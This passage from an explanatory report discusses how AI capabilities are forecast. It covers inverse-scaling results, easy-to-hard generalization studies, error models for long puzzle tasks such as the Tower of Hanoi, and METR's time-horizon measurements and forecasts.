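Saxena and colleagues then asked both models in each case to reason step by step. The smaller model's median advantage fell from eight questions to zero, but 96 of the 375 cases, about a quarter, still met the threshold. The larger model's reasoning accounts for only part of the drop, because the smaller model lost accuracy in 251 cases. Chance probably explains some of the drop too, as it does in Hakim's study, because the researchers selected the cases using the same scores that defined them. Only 133 cases passed a standard significance test, even before any correction for the thousands of comparisons. But the strongest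 cases look real. The six jigsaw, forensic and multi-view cases near the top of the list held up under every reordering of the answer options that the researchers tried.

### Reading a downward trend

A downward trend is fair evidence about models of the sizes tested, given the same kind of prompt, but weak evidence about much larger models. The contest's results are especially weak evidence about larger models because they come from models of 2023 or earlier that mostly answered without reasoning first. The image study is more relevant to current systems. Its step-by-step results are the most relevant part, because today's strongest models usually reason before they answer. But neither the image study nor Hakim's study included the leading closed models, and the ones that Gema and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier.

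A score far below chance also shows that a model is following some rule, whereas a score at chance does not. On a test with two options, a model that scores 20% picks the wrong one 80% of the time, which it could hardly do by guessing. A forecaster who reads the wrong answers may be able to find out what the rule is.

Knowing why performance declined does not clearly help predict whether it will recover in larger models. McKenzie and colleagues thought that declines caused by distractor tasks and misleading examples were consistent with a later recovery, and that the other two causes were harder to predict from. On PaLM, performance recovered or never fell on four of the six tasks in the first group and three of the five in the second. This difference is too small to be meaningful with so few tasks.

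Changing the prompt is a more useful check. Wei and colleagues added one solved example with its reasoning written out, and PaLM's 62-billion-parameter version rose from 44.8% to 90.8% on Hindsight Neglect. The 540-billion version scored 88.3% without that help, so the smaller model's result with the example would have been a good predictor. On NeQA, the same help raised the 62-billion version from 29.0% to 69.3%, but the 540-billion version reached only 40.0% unaided. The check can therefore show that models can do a task with help, but not when they will do it without help. It can also miss an ability. On Sig Figs, the largest PaLM scored 72.8% with a solved example alone, but 32.5% when the example included the reasoning.

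## Training on easy problems and testing on hard ones

Here the easy measure is a model's score on easy problems, and the hard target is its score on harder problems in the same subject. Training experiments can help show whether the two kinds of problem require a common ability. If training on easy problems alone improves performance on hard ones, which researchers call easy-to-hard generalization, the two kinds probably share some skill, and the easy score should help predict the hard one.

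But even if training on easy problems improves a model's scores on hard ones, its easy scores may not predict its hard scores. If the training raises its score on hard problems from 2% to 4%, some skill has carried over, but the model still fails nearly all of them. Scores on two tasks can also rise together when no skill carries over between them. Larger models tend to be better at both spelling and chemistry, so a spelling test might predict chemistry scores across many models even though practising spelling teaches no chemistry.

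### How well easy examples replace hard ones

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) used four sets of questions: ARC's school science questions, high-school and college science and mathematics questions from MMLU, the GSM8K word problems, and StrategyQA's yes-or-no trivia questions, which require combining several facts. It used seven measures of hardness, not all of which were available for every set. Six were human measures: school grade, expert rating, the type of thinking required, question length, answer length and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh was the loss of smaller language models on the right answer.

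Their main model was the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, without extra training to follow instructions. They put eight or ten solved examples in the prompt, either all easy or all hard, and tested the model on hard questions. They then calculated how much of the benefit of hard examples the easy ones provided:

share recovered = (score with easy examples − score with none) / (score with hard examples − score with none)

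If a model scores 40% with no examples, 49% with easy ones and 50% with hard ones, the easy examples recover 90% of the gap. The actual results were as follows:

| Questions | Measure of hardness | Share recovered | Margin of error (95%), in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School grade | 96% | ±10 |
| ARC | Expert rating | 98% | ±36 |
| ARC | Type of thinking | 100% | ±20 |
| MMLU | High school or college | 97% | ±59 |
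| GSM8K | Reasoning steps | 79% | ±60 |
| StrategyQA | Reasoning steps | 72% | ±93 |

The ARC results are fairly solid, but the margins of error on the other three sets are so wide that easy examples may have recovered less than half of the gap. A high share means only that easy examples help about as much as hard ones, and the model may still do poorly on hard questions.

On GSM8K as a whole, eight solved examples of mixed difficulty raised the model's accuracy from 4.8% to 56.2%. Eight examples can hardly teach a model arithmetic, so they must mostly have helped it use skills it already had. Hase and colleagues interpret their results the same way. A tester can therefore use easy examples to elicit a model's performance on hard tasks for which nobody has written solutions, but still has to run the hard test to find out the score. Very easy examples helped less. On college questions, the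 share recovered was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones.

### Solvers and graders

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used MATH, a set of competition math problems sorted into five difficulty levels, and treated levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. Models fine-tuned only on the easy problems did slightly worse on a test of all levels than models fine-tuned on all levels. With the better of two collections of training solutions, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 30.0% after training on easy problems and 31.4% after training on all levels. A 34-billion-parameter model scored 32.2% and 35.4%, respectively.

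The researchers also trained graders on easy problems only. A grader is a model that judges whether a solution is correct. A solver wrote many solutions to each test problem, and each solution counted as a vote for its answer, weighted by its grade. Suppose six solutions with a grade of 0.2 give the answer 12, and four with a grade of 0.9 give 15. A plain vote would choose 12, but the weighted vote chooses 15, by 3.6 to 1.2. Weighted voting beat plain voting, and by a larger margin on the hard problems.

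Graders also helped with programming. On APPS, a grader trained on introductory problems chose the best of 16 programs written by a 34-billion-parameter model. This raised the success rate on interview-level problems from 3.3% with a single program to 10.7%, and on competition problems from 0% to 3%.

A grader can only choose a right answer if the solver has written one. The solvers must therefore have been able to solve some of the hard problems occasionally, much like the rare successes that Hu and colleagues counted with PassUntil. Sun and colleagues then used the graders' scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, to make the 7-billion-parameter solver itself better. These are its scores when it gave one answer per problem:

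| Source of training solutions | Stage | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Before reinforcement learning | 28.2% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4 | After | 45.4% | 14.9% |
| ChatGPT | Before reinforcement learning | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| ChatGPT | After | 53.8% | 16.0% |

The easy scores rose by 17.2 and 9.7 points, but the hard scores rose by only 2.7 and 1.1. If both scores depended on a single ability, the Rasch model would predict hard scores of about 23% and 21% from the easy gains, assuming the problems within each group were equally hard. A forecaster using only the easy score during training would therefore have been too optimistic. The larger hard gain was about seven more problems solved out of roughly 260, which could be due to chance.

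### Ten levels of difficulty

Kordi and colleagues divided problems much more finely and used models' results to judge which ones were hard. They collected the answers of more than 4,000 language models to each of six sets of questions: ARC, GSM8K, MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard, the hardest level of MATH, and MuSR, which contains questions about long stories such as murder mysteries. They estimated each question's difficulty with an item response model and split each set into ten equal groups by difficulty. They then fine-tuned a model on one group, tested it on the other nine, and compared its scores before and after fine-tuning. They repeated this for every group and for seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

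Models usually improved most on the groups next to the one they had trained on. The gains shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and some scores fell below the untrained model's. On MMLU-Pro, training on the easiest tenth helped with other easy questions, but performance quickly got worse from the sixth group onwards. Training on the hardest tenth of BIG-Bench Hard lowered scores on easy questions. On GSM8K, Alibaba's Qwen models showed moderate transfer, but Meta's Llama models showed hardly any. Training on ARC made almost no difference to scores on any group.

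If a model scores lower than it did before training, the training harmed it, but the difference in difficulty between the training and test questions may not be the cause. Every model got much worse when the researchers trained it on MATH's own solutions, so they used solutions written by language models instead. Some groups of questions were also very small, with about 76 questions each for MuSR and 117 for ARC.

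Two newer Qwen3 models, whose answers had not gone into the paper's difficulty estimates, scored lower on each harder group of questions. Older models' results therefore predicted which questions would be hard for newer models, even though training on easy questions did little to improve performance on hard ones.

### What people and models find hard

Kordi and colleagues also compared their difficulty estimates with human measures. Most of the correlations were weak, and some were negative:

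| Questions | Human measure | Correlation with difficulty for models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | Answer length | 0.56 |
| GSM8K | Reasoning steps | 0.49 |
| MATH | Reasoning steps | −0.08 |
| MMLU-Pro | Answer length | −0.28 |

A third-grade ARC question about the effect of pushing a rolling ball in the direction it is already moving was in the hardest tenth for models, and two models with at least 70 billion parameters got it wrong. An eighth-grade question about the harm done by dams was in the easiest tenth.

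Answer length is a crude measure of how hard people find a question, and using only the hardest level of MATH leaves less variation to correlate. Correlations between single questions can also be weak even when averages show a clear trend. Hase and colleagues found that accuracy was lower on harder questions for nearly all of their human measures of difficulty.

Exam results are a better measure of human difficulty. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, used medical licensing, English reading and SAT questions whose difficulty for students was known. They asked more than 20 models to estimate how hard each question would be for students, and the estimates correlated with the students' results at 0.28 on average. Difficulty calculated from the models' errors matched the students' results even less well, partly because many questions that students found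 hard were trivial for the models, and questions that every model gets right cannot be ranked by errors.

*The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, found more agreement between people and models about which puzzles are hard. Aya Expanse, an open model with 32 billion parameters, solved 46.8% of the puzzles solved in all three human attempts and 17.8% of the 43 solved in none. But OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of those 43. Knowledge also affects which questions models find hard. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) found that models had more trouble than people with Japanese quiz questions whose answers had no Wikipedia entry.

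Difficulty estimates based on models may also go out of date. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained simple formulas to predict a problem's difficulty from a model's internal activity. The best predictions correlated at 0.88 with difficulty for human contestants on competition problems, but at only 0.58 with difficulty for other language models on GSM8K. The figures come from different problems, so the source of the ratings may not explain the whole gap. However, as one small model improved through reinforcement learning, its internal activity predicted the human ratings better and the model-based ratings worse.

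### Why the results conflict

The three main studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Whose difficulty | Groups | Training | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | Mostly people's | Easy and hard, often with a middle group left out | A few examples in the prompt, or fine-tuning on 160 | Training on hard questions |
| Sun and colleagues | People's | Levels 1–3 and 4–5 | Fine-tuning, graders and reinforcement learning | Training on all levels |
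| Kordi and colleagues | Models' | Ten | Fine-tuning on one group | No training |

The results conflict partly because the studies make different comparisons. If easy and hard training each added one point to a model's score on hard questions, Hase and colleagues would report that easy training recovered 100% of the gap, while Kordi and colleagues would report a negligible gain. The models' prior training also matters. Hase's Llama 2 had no instruction training, so examples could bring out a lot of unused ability, whereas Kordi's models had already learned to follow instructions.

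Kordi and colleagues blame human ratings and coarse difficulty groups. A set that people rate as easy contains questions that are hard for models, so a model trained on it also trains on hard questions. Coarse groups can also put problems of similar difficulty, such as levels 3 and 4 of MATH, on opposite sides of the split between easy and hard. This is probably part of the explanation, but Hase's team also found high recovery when they used smaller models' loss to measure hardness.

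The amount of training data can change the result too. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, generated arithmetic word problems whose difficulty depended on the number of operations. Fine-tuning on easy problems improved performance on easy tests but worsened it on harder ones. Fine-tuning on very hard problems with too little data worsened performance at every difficulty level. The best difficulty for training rose as the amount of data grew, and it was higher for stronger models.

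Reinforcement learning can give different results from fine-tuning. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on levels 1 to 3 of MATH solved 29.0% of level 4 problems, compared with 12.5% for one trained on all five levels. The model trained on easier problems still did better when both models trained on the same number of problems. *The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) compared reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and examples in the prompt, and found that gains shrink as test problems become less like the training problems. When the researchers put the same problem in a new setting, a model trained by reinforcement learning still chose the wrong algorithm less often, but a fine-tuned model lost most of that improvement.

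The studies support fairly narrow claims. A few easy examples can bring out a model's existing ability on hard questions, graders trained on easy problems can help find right answers to harder ones, and fine-tuning on a narrow range of difficulty often teaches a model little about problems outside that range. None of the three main studies tested how accurately scores on easy tasks forecast scores on hard ones, and all three used open models that are now well behind the strongest systems.

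### Harder problems and problems in a different form

A test can differ from the target in form as well as difficulty. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) gave models planning problems in three forms: ordinary language, computer code, and graphs that list the steps and the links between them. In one problem, a person buying headphones spends 15 minutes finding out what is available, 15 minutes reading reviews, 1 minute adding a pair to the cart and 3 minutes entering card details. The person can watch a 10-minute video review while reading the reviews, so the video adds no time, and the shortest possible total is 15 + 15 + 1 + 3 = 34 minutes. The graph and code versions require the same calculation.

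The researchers trained small Qwen models on 802 simpler problems, with at most 14 steps and links in total, and tested them on more complex problems in the same form. Performance on the complex problems improved under three of the four training methods, though accuracy still fell as complexity rose. It did not improve with fine-tuning on answers without reasoning, which is probably close to what Kordi and colleagues did with multiple-choice questions.

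Models had more trouble when the form of the problem changed. Training on code or graphs gave little or no reliable improvement on the same kind of problem in ordinary language, and sometimes made performance worse. In the headphones problem, a model trained on graphs added up all five times and answered 44 minutes. This suggests that forecasters may learn more from an easier test in the same form as the target than from one that is as hard as the target but in a different form.

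However, a model that does poorly on a new form of a problem may still have learned something useful. Lin and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning for 40 steps on graphs and then 40 on ordinary language. It solved 78.2% of the ordinary-language problems, compared with 69.8% for a model that spent all 80 steps on ordinary language. The graph training evidently helped the model learn the ordinary-language version, although a test straight after the graph training would have shown little sign of this benefit.

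## Puzzles that grow longer

School and university problems differ in many ways besides difficulty, so when a forecast from one to the other fails, it is hard to tell why. Some puzzles avoid this because their rules stay the same while the solution gets longer. In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest disk at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The player must clear away all the smaller disks before moving the largest, then put them back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks need 2^n − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten. The easy measure is a model's accuracy on single moves or short puzzles, and the hard target is a complete solution to a long puzzle.

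### The constant-error model

Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p, whatever the step and whatever came before, and that a single mistake ruins the solution. Its chance of completing k steps is then p^k, the same arithmetic that turned steady gains per digit into jumps in exact-match scores. To find the length H at which the success rate is s, set p^H = s and take logarithms:

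H = ln s / ln p

For a 50% success rate and p = 0.99, H is −0.693 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps.

| Accuracy per step | Length at 50% success | Chance of solving seven disks (127 moves) | Chance of solving ten disks (1,023 moves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 28% | 0.003% |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 88% | 36% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 99% | 90% |

When a model is nearly perfect on single steps, halving its error rate doubles the length of task it can complete. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to the single-step score, but it makes that length ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that tests of short tasks can therefore make progress look slow when this length is growing exponentially.

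The same arithmetic makes forecasting difficult. A model with 99% accuracy gets 100 steps in a row right 37% of the time, and one with 99.9% accuracy does so 90% of the time. A model that gets 100 steps in a row right could therefore belong in either row of the table, and its chance of solving the ten-disk puzzle could be almost zero or more than a third.

### Apple's four puzzles

The best-known study of such puzzles comes from researchers at Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used the Tower of Hanoi and three others:

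- In Checker Jumping, two rows of n checkers swap places by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own agent is there.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

They tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without long reasoning, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and its non-reasoning counterpart V3, and OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made about 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move.

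On the smallest puzzles, the versions without long reasoning matched or beat the reasoning versions and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but on the largest, both kinds of model scored close to zero. As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought, then shortened them near the point where accuracy collapsed, even though they had plenty of their token allowance left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

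The sudden collapse is weaker evidence for that than it looks, because a constant error rate per move would also make success fall sharply. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which would roughly square the success rate. A model that solves 90% of puzzles at one size would then solve 81% at the next, followed by 66%, 43%, 18% and 3%. R1 solved 18% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine disks, where a constant error rate would produce 3% success, or less than one expected success in 25 attempts.

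Other results in the study do conflict with a constant error rate. Under that model, the first mistake should come after about 1/(1 − p) moves on average, however many disks there are. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves on the ten-disk puzzle but erred before move 50 with twelve disks. Accuracy also differed greatly between puzzles. The same model was nearly perfect on five disks, which take 31 moves, yet failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing may be rarer in the training data. A forecaster therefore can't assume that step accuracy on one puzzle will hold on another.

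When the researchers put a solution method in the prompt, the models still collapsed at about the same sizes. For the Tower of Hanoi, this suggests that the models had trouble carrying out the steps rather than finding them. The Checker Jumping result is less informative because the supplied method was a trial-and-error search, which left the models to find the right moves.

### Disputes over the collapse

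Some readers took the study as a verdict on language models in general. Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* called it "truly embarrassing" that the models could not reliably solve a puzzle that a patient seven-year-old can learn. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the design of the tests had caused the failures, and made three main objections.

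One explanation was that models run out of tokens. A move takes about ten tokens to write, so a limit of 64,000 tokens allows a twelve-disk solution but not a thirteen-disk one. The reasoning has to fit within the limit too, according to a replication quoted in *Give Me a Reason(ing) Model*. Shojaee and colleagues accepted this explanation for the largest puzzles and removed those with more than twelve disks. But performance collapsed at around eight or nine disks, well within the limit. Lawsen suggests that models cut their answers short by choice, and cites one that stopped to avoid making its answer too long. That can explain unfinished lists of moves, but not the wrong moves that typically appeared about 40 moves into the 255-move solution for eight disks.

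Lawsen also pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, so the study had marked models as wrong for not solving impossible puzzles. This was clearly a mistake, and the revised paper drops those cases. The mistake does not affect the models' failures with three pairs.

For the third objection, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. They were very accurate and used under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are probably in the training data, and that they wanted to test step-by-step reasoning without tools. The two sides are describing different hard tasks to forecast. If the real task allows the model to write and run a program, its accuracy at listing moves one by one is the wrong easy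 measure to use.

Researchers in Spain later repeated key experiments. According to The Decoder, they largely confirmed Apple's observations but disputed the interpretation.

### Following a plan that someone else supplies

Sinha and colleagues wanted to measure execution alone, so they designed a task that supplies the plan and all the necessary knowledge. The knowledge is in the prompt, as a dictionary that gives each of a set of five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model receives a word as its plan, looks up the word's number and adds it to a running total.

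They first tested open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. The constant-error formula predicts that a model with only 99% accuracy per turn would last 69 turns before its success rate fell to 50%. The best model, Alibaba's Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns was dropping as the task went on, whereas the formula assumes it stays constant.

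To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers in the conversation with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, which shows that the length of a conversation does some harm by itself. The more errors they inserted, the lower accuracy fell. They call this effect self-conditioning, and think it happens because training teaches a model to continue a text in the way it has been going. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled long error-free histories almost perfectly, but inserted errors still lowered their accuracy.

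The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer. They were just as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong, perhaps because they worked out each turn without referring to those answers.

The researchers also measured how many additions reasoning models could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the error rate is the same at every step, GPT-5's result corresponds to 99.99% accuracy per step and Gemini's to 99.8%. A test of single additions would barely distinguish these two models, although GPT-5 could handle tasks 18 times as long.

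Even for reasoning models, though, constant error may describe long tasks badly. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and R1 eight repetitive tasks of varying length, including the Tower of Hanoi with the method supplied. They report that a formula with a constant, independent error rate fits poorly. In their account, small inaccuracies in how a model weighs earlier text build up over the length of the task, and a mistake occurs when the total crosses a threshold. Their own formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, it reduces to

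accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r × c²))

where c is the length of the task. This curve stays near 100% for longer than p^k does and then drops faster. Suppose that a model succeeds on 90% of tasks with 100 steps:

| Length | Constant error | Raju and Netrapalli's formula, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 95% | 99.99% |
| 100 steps | 90% | 90% |
| 200 steps | 81% | 44% |
| 400 steps | 66% | 13% |

A forecaster who assumed constant error would be far too optimistic about the longer tasks. The two-number formula fitted nearly all the tasks, but it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, possibly because the model switched methods as the numbers got longer. When the prompt forced the model to use one method, the formula fitted again. Raju and Netrapalli fitted these curves after they had the results.

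### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) successfully used accuracy on single steps to plan a very long task, the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They made a separate request to the model for every move. Each request contained only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, so earlier text could not accumulate and mislead the model. The error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of disks grew.

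An error rate of one in 1,000 would still make success practically impossible over a million moves. The researchers therefore had the model answer each request several times, until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, and the chance of a perfect run is 99.9%.

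Meyerson and colleagues estimated the error rates of several models on a sample of moves, chose OpenAI's small GPT-4.1-mini, and calculated that a lead of three votes would give at least a 95% chance of success. In the full run, every move chosen by vote was correct. This is a single run, but it tested a forecast from an easy measure to a much harder target. The forecast depended on mistakes being nearly independent. In two trials on the same 10,000 moves, the model never got the same move wrong twice. During the full run, it did get some moves wrong repeatedly, especially in overlong or badly formatted answers, so the researchers discarded such answers.

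### Puzzles with a few hard steps

The same approach failed on Checker Jumping. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and o4-mini on low reasoning effort, along with two open models, and put the best strategy in the prompt. In the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini made errors at a low, even rate across steps. Nearly every step in Checker Jumping was easy, but at some puzzle sizes both OpenAI models got a few steps wrong more than half the time. Voting can't correct those steps, because the wrong answer usually wins.

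Pushkin and Abbé's remedy was to have the model work out eight steps ahead whenever its answers disagreed, and to combine the votes from overlapping attempts. These are GPT-5.2's success rates over 50 runs:

| Checkers of each colour | Moves | One step at a time, with voting | With steps worked out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
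| 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |

With simple voting, success depended on whether a puzzle contained a step that GPT-5.2 found hard, so a longer puzzle could be easier than a shorter one. Average accuracy across steps does not show whether a puzzle contains such a step. Suppose a model gets 254 of 255 steps right 99.99% of the time and the remaining one 40% of the time. Its average accuracy is 99.75%, and at that accuracy the voting formula with k = 3 forecasts almost certain success. But the model would win the vote on the hard step only 23% of the time, and requiring a larger lead would lower that figure. The hard steps also differed between models, so one model's results would not show where another will fail.

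On some puzzles, newer models' accuracy collapses at a higher level of difficulty than older models' did, but it still collapses. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle at increasing levels of difficulty. All six solved the first two levels of the Tower of Hanoi, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth. GPT-5 Pro failed the fourth level but did far better than the other models on logic puzzles that require satisfying a list of true-or-false conditions. Utsho and colleagues treat an abrupt fall in accuracy as a sign of shallow pattern matching, but the constant-error formula, which they also use, produces an abrupt fall even without shallow pattern matching.

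Step accuracy is therefore a good basis for a forecast when the tester samples steps from all parts of the long task, under the conditions the model will face there, and finds that errors are evenly spread and independent. Accuracy on the opening steps alone is much less reliable. A simple check is to run the task at two manageable lengths. If the error rate is constant, the success rate at double the length should be about the square of the rate at the shorter length. If it is much lower, the forecast for longer tasks will be too high. The forecast can also be too low, because the formula assumes that no mistake can be repaired. That is true for a list of puzzle moves, but in software work the model can discover a mistake through a failed test and still have time to fix it.

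## Short software tasks and long ones

In software work, a model can fix its own mistakes, so its accuracy on single steps is a poor guide to whether it can finish a long task. METR instead measures success on whole tasks and sorts them by how long they take people. It uses current models' success on easier tasks, which take people between a second and about 30 hours, to forecast later models' success on harder ones, which take weeks or months.

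### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks. Of these, 66 are single actions that take up to 30 seconds, 97 take between a minute and about 30 hours, and seven are machine learning research problems of about eight hours each. Some examples:

| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick the shell script out of four file names |
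| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix an error in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Rewrite parts of a tool for testing trading strategies, aiming to make it 30 times faster |

The calculation has four steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. If there are no usable times, METR estimates the length.
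2. An AI agent, here a model with tools for running code, attempts each task several times. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to task length.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon, and the length at which it crosses 80% is its 80% horizon.

The curve is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. It works like the Rasch model, except that a task's difficulty comes from the logarithm of human working time instead of from models' results. The horizon for any success rate p is

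h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of about 0.6 for each doubling of task length, which corresponds to a β of 0.87. A model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes then has an 80% horizon of 60 × (1/4)^(1/0.87), or about 12 minutes. Kwa and colleagues also found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons.

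A one-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with a one-hour horizon can also have a better or worse than even chance on a particular one-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

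The hours also reflect how long a task takes a newcomer, since the people METR timed had no more background on it than a new hire would. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the people who maintained the code.

### The 2025 forecast and later results

In March 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. They extended the trend to forecast that horizons would reach one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. Going from 50 minutes to 167 hours requires about 7.6 doublings, which would take until the middle of 2029 at seven months each.

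Horizons soon pulled ahead of that trend:

| Model | Months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Forecast from a seven-month doubling | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6 | 1.5 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 2.0 hours | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2.7 hours | About 12 hours |

The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even its lower end is nearly twice the forecast.

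Some forecasters had at first expected even faster growth. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt recalled in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was just over a quarter of that. The same post put the doubling time at 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

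In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, with a larger set of tasks and new estimates for 14 models. Most of the new estimates were within the old margins of error. But older models' horizons tended to fall and recent models' to rise, which made the trend steeper. For models released since 2024, the doubling time dropped from 109 days to 89. The models had not changed, so the difference came entirely from how METR tested them.

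*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* interpreted the new results as showing that time horizons were growing tenfold a year. It forecast that this growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable fraction of developers' spending on computing power and spending on it could no longer grow so fast.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling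 time is roughly 3.6 months. At that rate, growth was still about tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not arrived.

On the original 2025 trend, the horizon would have doubled three times in the 21 months between the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and November 2026, reaching 6.7 hours, about a sixth of a 40-hour week. A doubling time of four months would have given 32 hours. Kwa and colleagues correctly expected exponential growth, but their long-run average was too slow for the years that followed. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months from 40 hours, it will reach a working month around the middle of 2027, more than a year before the earliest date they forecast.

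### A forecast abandoned after seven weeks

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who later joined METR, also had to choose between the long-run trend and the recent one. On 14 January 2026, Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, about five hours. Cotra calculated that the long-run trend would bring the longest horizon to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because growth might have sped up, Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

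In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published seven weeks later, Cotra (2026) judged the forecast much too low. Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, which was already half the median forecast with ten months left in the year. Cotra also noted that, of the 19 software tasks in METR's set that would take people longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra now guessed that agents would have a horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of 2026, if it could still be measured.

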